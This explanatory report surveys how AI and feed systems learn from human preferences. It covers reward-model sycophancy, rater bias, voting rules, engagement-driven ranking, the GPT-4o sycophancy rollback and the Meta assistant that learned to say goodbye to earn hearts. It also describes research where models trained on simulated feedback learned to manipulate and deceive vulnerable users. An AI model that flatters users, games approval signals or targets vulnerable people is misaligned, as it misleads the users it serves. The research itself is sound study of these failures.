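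Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions that included a user's mistaken belief. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the belief scored higher on average than answers that corrected it. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers made agreement more common on these questions but less common on the rest, so optimisation isn't harmful in itself. They propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing answers to keep agreement at its starting level, but this requires a reliable way to detect when an answer endorses a false belief.

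It is less clear that raters generally want to be flattered. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how often raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers in three datasets:

| Dataset | Raters | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% |
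| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% |

In the remaining pairs, the answers were equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable answer had a 23-point advantage in Chatbot Arena but a 2-point disadvantage in Community Alignment. So both the size and the direction of the bias seem to depend on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge.

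Companies often check the quality of ratings by seeing whether raters agree. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that this check doesn't remove errors that raters share from working under the same conditions. Correcting one bias can cause other problems. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a case in which trying to remove the preference for length more than doubled failures on prompts where people wanted a longer answer.

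### Different answers for different people

A company that knows which answer each user prefers can give them that one. In the first example, giving A to the 60% who prefer it and B to the other 40% produces an average utility of 4.6, more than giving everyone the same answer would. The company doesn't need to know how strong anyone's preference is. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that averaging is worst for people with several minority tastes, who may get the wrong tone, level of detail and style all at once.

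Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to groups that the company names in advance. The groups can overlap, so a user might be both a student and a nurse. Their method learns one model that adapts to each user's groups, and the model achieves Gölz and colleagues' best possible bound on distortion for every group at once. The method needs only one comparison per user, though small groups require a larger total sample. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

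A group's distortion can approach 1 if nearly everyone in it has the same favourite answer. But the method can't improve on the old worst case if the group labels are unrelated to people's tastes. Income would be a useful label for the admissions chatbot, but if the company had recorded only the students' ages, the chatbot might still leave out the grants.

Some methods try to discover the groups. The method in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) infers a user's type and makes the reward depend on it. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues that comparing two answers isn't enough when the differences between raters are unobserved, and that raters should compare three. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences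 with Hidden Context* (2024) treats the conflicting preferences of hidden groups as separate goals and looks for models that can't serve one goal better without serving another worse. The company still has to choose among those models.

An even split may come from groups of raters who disagree or from raters who think neither answer is better. *What Does Disagreement Mean* (2026) shows that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases. Letting raters abstain provides some of the missing information, as it did in the experiments on incomplete preferences.

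Personalisation can also make shared errors worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. They added the profile to the prompt rather than training a personal reward, but a personalised system would use similar information. Some decisions also have to be the same for everyone, such as whether a chatbot should explain how to make a weapon, because they affect more people than the user who asks.

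### Choosing the voting rule

For shared decisions, a company can at least choose the rule for combining the ratings. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that pooled training already applies such a rule implicitly. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, design training objectives that approximate two other rules. Copeland's rule favours the answer that wins the most majority contests, and Kemeny's picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. In the example with three answers, both rank A first, while the Borda count ranks B first.

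These rules need enough comparisons between each pair of answers to tell which one the majority prefers. They may also face majority cycles, like the one among the three friends planning a holiday. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes such cycles as almost certain when many raters have varied preferences. No single reward function can reproduce a cycle, but Nash learning can handle one by sometimes giving users one answer and sometimes another.

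Changing the rule for combining ratings does not recover how strongly people feel. A majority rule would still choose A over B if 60% of raters slightly preferred A and the other 40% strongly preferred B.

### Asking how much it matters

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, ask raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They focus mainly on trade-offs between prompts. If one model fixes a dangerous medical error and another improves the style of two harmless answers, counting wins favours the second model. Comparing the amounts raters would pay can favour the first, because raters may value fixing the error more than both style improvements combined.

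They collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five raters, who reported that naming an amount took only 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. In one test, raters also said which they preferred overall of two models that differed on just three prompts. Training on the amounts selected a model that the rater liked at least as much as the other in 90% of cases, compared with 83% for training on wins alone. In a more realistic test, both kinds of training picked the raters' preferred answers about equally often. But training on the amounts did better when the results were weighted by what raters said they would pay, scoring 56.7% compared with 52.8%.

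The raters didn't actually pay, so the amounts they gave may not reflect what the improvements were worth to them. Whitfill and Slocum also aimed to serve one preference, the developer's, so their results don't show how to compare different people. A rich rater may offer more than a poor one for an improvement that matters less to her. Whitfill and Slocum adjust for differences in scale by dividing each rater's amounts by how much those amounts vary. This preserves differences in how much a rater cares about each prompt, but it makes someone who cares more about everything look the same as someone who cares less.

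### Raters who exaggerate

A rater who expects her answers to shape the model may also state an amount she would never pay. Raters can manipulate ordinary comparisons too. In the example with three answers, the 60% who rank A first could make A win by pretending to prefer C to B. B's average share of wins would fall from 70% to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would come first with 60%.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that a single dishonest rater can ruin the result of one existing method in the worst case. They also prove that, without further assumptions, any method under which raters never gain by lying can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average utility with k raters. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either always follow one particular rater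 or always choose between the same two options. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) takes random dictatorship, which picks a rater at random and follows that person's ranking, as its main example of a rule that gives people no reason to lie.

Kleine Buening and colleagues' remedy is to estimate how much weight each rater puts on each feature of an answer, then take the median weight for each feature. If three raters give brevity weights of 1, 2 and 3, the median is 2, and the third rater can't change it by claiming a weight of 100. Under their assumptions, raters then have little to gain from lying, and the model approaches the best one as the numbers of raters and ratings grow.

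The company has to collect many ratings from each person and record who gave each one. The method also assumes that a rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the model can adjust each feature without affecting the others. The second assumption would fail if, for instance, shorter answers always left something out. The median also doesn't depend on how far a rater is from the middle, so a rater who sincerely cares a lot about brevity gets no extra influence.

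## Systems that learn from use and change their users

Unlike raters, people scrolling through a feed usually don't think of themselves as giving an opinion, but the platform still learns from what they click, watch and share. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the chips or hopes somebody will take the bowl away.

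### Two selves and one feed

In one model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and only the reflective self's preferences count. The platform's designers want to make users happy but can observe only how much each user consumes.

A user looks at posts or videos one at a time. Each is worth v on average to her reflective self, and takes up time she could have spent on something worth W. After each item, she still wants more with probability q. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing. But she can't always leave at that point, because each item has a probability p of appealing to her impulsive self, which moves on to the next item before her reflective self can stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness.

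A session therefore has two parts. The first lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and she gains v − W from each. The second lasts p/(1 − p) items, and she loses W on each. Adding the two parts gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average value to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Her reflective self foresees this value before she opens the app, and she stays away if it is negative. The table shows the formulas' results for some invented feeds, with W = 1.

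| Feed | v | q | p | Items per session | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More enjoyable and rather moreish | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Very moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Padded | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Extremely moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The second to fifth feeds all produce longer sessions than the original, so a platform that judged them by session length would count each as an improvement. But two of them make her worse off. The very moreish feed keeps her after she has had enough. The padded feed wastes her time without involving her impulsive self, for example with a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done.

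If the platform keeps making the original feed more moreish, her sessions get longer until p reaches 5/6, when they average 10 items and are worth nothing to her. Beyond that point she stops using the app, which could explain why heavy users sometimes delete their accounts without warning.

Engagement and value move together for other kinds of content. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising session length comes close to maximising value if no content is very moreish and all of it is worth about the same per item. They compare such content to a bowl of salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. A longer session then mostly means that the user stayed interested for longer.

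A platform can't tell from session length whether people value its content or just find it hard to stop using, but other data would help. It could ask users how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction first rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop using. The platform could also suggest a break and see how many people leave at once, since those who still want more will carry on. It could also check whether a change that lengthens sessions leads fewer people to open the app.

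The model assumes that the reflective self is the one to serve, which is the same judgement as setting β to 1 for someone with present bias. It also treats tastes as fixed, although the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggested that using apps makes people want them more later. Because it compares using a platform only with staying off it, it can't detect a trap like the one on TikTok, where many students stay because everyone else does.

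### What Twitter showed and what users wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked for such a gap on Twitter (now X). Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. They then went through the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

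The chronological tweets are a useful comparison because an angry feed might only mean that the user follows angry people. Any difference between a user's two sets of tweets comes from the ranking.

Overall, users liked the ranked feed's tweets slightly more than the chronological feed's, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so engagement overstated how well the ranking served them, especially for political tweets.

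The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations, and by 0.75 among political tweets). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Readers felt somewhat worse about their opponents after seeing them. This feeling may not last, since a separate study of Facebook and Instagram found that their ranking algorithms had no significant effect on such attitudes over three months.

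Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked tweets by what users said they wanted. From the roughly 20 tweets that each user had rated, they kept the ten with the highest ratings. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's feed. They were also less hostile, almost entirely because fewer of them attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed, and there were fewer tweets from the other side.

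Asking people what they want may therefore give them a more one-sided feed. A study of Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues found the opposite for race and religion, where ranking by stated preference reduced the share of posts from the user's own group. People may want to avoid political opponents even after reflection, and not just on impulse. If so, a designer who follows their considered preferences will help them do it.

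Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally rated tweets by favoring the less hostile ones. This made the feed much less hostile without making it more one-sided. However, this ranking adds a social goal to the users' own preferences, and somebody has to choose that goal.

The simulation had only about 20 tweets per user, half of them chosen for engagement, so a platform with millions of tweets might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. And the chronological feed reflected the algorithm as well as their own choices, because the algorithm influences which accounts people discover and follow.

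### Assistants trained on approval

A thumbs-up can also mislead, although it looks like better evidence than a click because the user is at least expressing an opinion. OpenAI found this in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in its assistant ChatGPT, led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it called an early assessment, the company said it believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Fresher data and changes to the model's memory may also have contributed, so the episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

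Before the launch, OpenAI tried the model on a few users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout. Users' approval had influenced both the training and the decision to launch, so the trial was unlikely to catch a fault that users enjoyed.

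In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added sycophancy tests and committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when trial results look good.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta measured what happens as training puts more weight on user approval. Their signal of approval was the heart that people can leave on a message from the Meta AI assistant. About one message in a thousand gets one. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in how much weight this prediction had. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

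| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as a conversation ends, so the assistant learned to end conversations. The version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in every message. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Their tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

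Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with actual changes in the number of hearts, so poor prediction doesn't explain these results. Han and colleagues had also found that new users who gave more hearts were more likely to be using the assistant a week later. But both patterns came from assistants that hadn't been trained to earn hearts. Once hearts became a training goal, the assistant could get more of them without giving people more of whatever had made them come back.

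The largest study from 2026, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues), used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for three risks: that the user might come to believe something false, let Claude make a moral judgement for them, or let it take over a personal decision. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, involving false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

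In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe risks got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. When users had visibly acted on Claude's advice, for instance by sending a message it had written for them, many expressed regret and their ratings were well below average. But when users had visibly adopted a false belief, their ratings were above average. People can mark down an answer for harm they notice, but someone who has just come to believe a conspiracy theory thinks the assistant has helped.

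This is a particular danger when users are distressed. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for well-being, describes families who found that a relative had come to treat ordinary supportive language as part of the evidence for a delusion.

In Sharma and colleagues' study, only some users left ratings, and each rating covered a whole conversation, so the ratings don't show that people would have disliked a more careful answer. Some users may also want to hand over decisions. In another test, the researchers generated 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts and used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best. This did not much change how common harmful deference was. Training for honesty and harmlessness may have prevented the reward model from favouring harmfully deferential answers, but it did not teach the model to avoid them reliably.

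### When a system can change what people want

Flattery can also change what people want to do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did. In the same study, even brief conversations with a flattering model made people more convinced they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Users may then sincerely approve of the advice that made them less willing to apologise.

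*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for systems that change their users. Ordinary reward learning scores every action with one reward function, R. The framework instead uses R_θ, where θ is the person's current state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the outside world, and the same action may score differently under different values of θ. A designer who wants to add up the rewards must therefore choose which θ to use.

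Their main example is Bob, whose feed can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He starts out disliking them, but one day of exposure turns him into a believer. Suppose the sceptical Bob scores each day of conspiracy theories at −100 and the believing Bob scores it at +100, while a day without them scores 0 for both. Over ten days, the totals are:

| Which of Bob's preferences judge each day | Conspiracy theories every day | Leave him alone |
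|---|---|---|
| Those he has at the start | −1,000 | 0 |
| Those he has on that day | +800 | 0 |
| Those he has at the end | +1,000 | 0 |

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems come close to using the last two rows. A recommender that maximises clicks over time counts each click as the user's judgement at that moment. In RLHF, raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Both methods can reward a system for changing people, even if nobody intended that.

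Making a system less far-sighted helps in some cases. If the system scores each day by Bob's preferences on that day, converting him breaks even after two days and yields a net gain only from the third, so a system that plans one day ahead would leave him alone. But it would also favour clickbait, which gets more clicks today but loses users' trust later. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid this. And if the system instead scores each day by Bob's final preferences, converting him yields a net gain even within a single day.

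In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else. A company that checked a few hundred typical conversations could easily miss this. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how often models manipulate or deceive real users.

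### Earlier, later or reflective preferences

Using a person's earlier preferences as the standard protects Bob if he starts out sceptical, but it also stops people from changing their minds. If the system first learns Bob's preferences when he is already a believer, it will keep him a believer and pull him back if he starts to doubt.

Earlier preferences can also justify a change that the person will hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but being a poet would make him miserable. An assistant that served this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however much he came to dislike it.

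Judging a system by its users' later preferences takes account of what they learn. Someone who was bored by maths at 12 may be glad at 20 that a tutor persisted. But this standard also rewards the system for any change that makes people easier to please, whether or not the change is good for them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. An assistant that maximises her eventual satisfaction might score higher by easing her worries about her health until she enjoys fast food without guilt.

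The designer could instead give priority to a person's reflective preferences, as the two-self model does, or to those she would have without her biases. This works well if the designer picks the right preferences, but the framework can't identify them. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe a harmful change or a welcome one. If the feed offered Bob exercise classes that he dreaded at first and loved after a day, every total in the table would be the same, but most people would now want the system to persist. Using reflective preferences doesn't solve the poet's problem either, because he might endorse his ambition after long reflection and still hate the life.

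Another possibility is to use the preferences people would have developed if the system had done nothing. This avoids rewarding the system for making people easier to please, but it gives up on helping them develop better preferences. It also requires predicting how they would have changed without the system.

Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter test, under which a system may act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as inaction under every set of preferences they could come to have. This resembles the multi-self standard for present bias and has a similar weakness. Nothing the feed could do about conspiracy theories would satisfy both the sceptical Bob and the believing Bob, so it must do nothing. The same rule might prevent a tutor or therapy chatbot from doing its job.

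They compare eight standards and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends whose preferences are changing in ways most of us find acceptable, even without a theory of how to do it.

### Letting users say what they want

Some platforms now let users state their preferences directly. Instagram's Your Algorithm shows users the topics it has inferred they like, and lets them remove topics or type in what they want to see more or less of. According to Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*, Instagram started testing it on its short videos in October 2025 and extended it to the main feed in June 2026. PhoneArena's *Instagram is giving you the reins for its algorithm with a Reels update* (2025) mentions a similar feature on Threads that lets users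 adjust their feed by writing a post tagged "dear algo".

Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, says that people used to be able to shape their feeds by choosing whom to follow, but that this "quietly stopped working" as recommendations took over. Bell (2026) reports in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that Instagram's new control handles only topics, and that asking it for more posts from accounts you follow doesn't work. Hutchinson (2026) finds in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* that further tests later that month also failed to address some of users' biggest requests.

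Topics may be too broad a category. The Twitter users liked the political tweets in their chronological feeds better than the ones the algorithm picked, so they didn't object to politics itself. A switch that turned politics up or down would not have let them ask for less hostility.

There is little evidence yet on whether the control works. Bell gives no figures on how many people use it. Social Media Today predicts that people won't bother, but offers no data. Most participants in the phone experiment used their optional time limits, but the researchers had guided them through the choice. Far fewer people may use a menu they have to find for themselves.

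Low use of the menu would not show that people are happy with their feeds, any more than staying with a default pension plan shows that an employee wants it. Instagram could learn more by opening the menu automatically for a random group of users, then asking them and a comparison group a few weeks later whether their feeds had improved. It shouldn't rely on time spent in the app to judge the result, because people who get what they came for may leave sooner.
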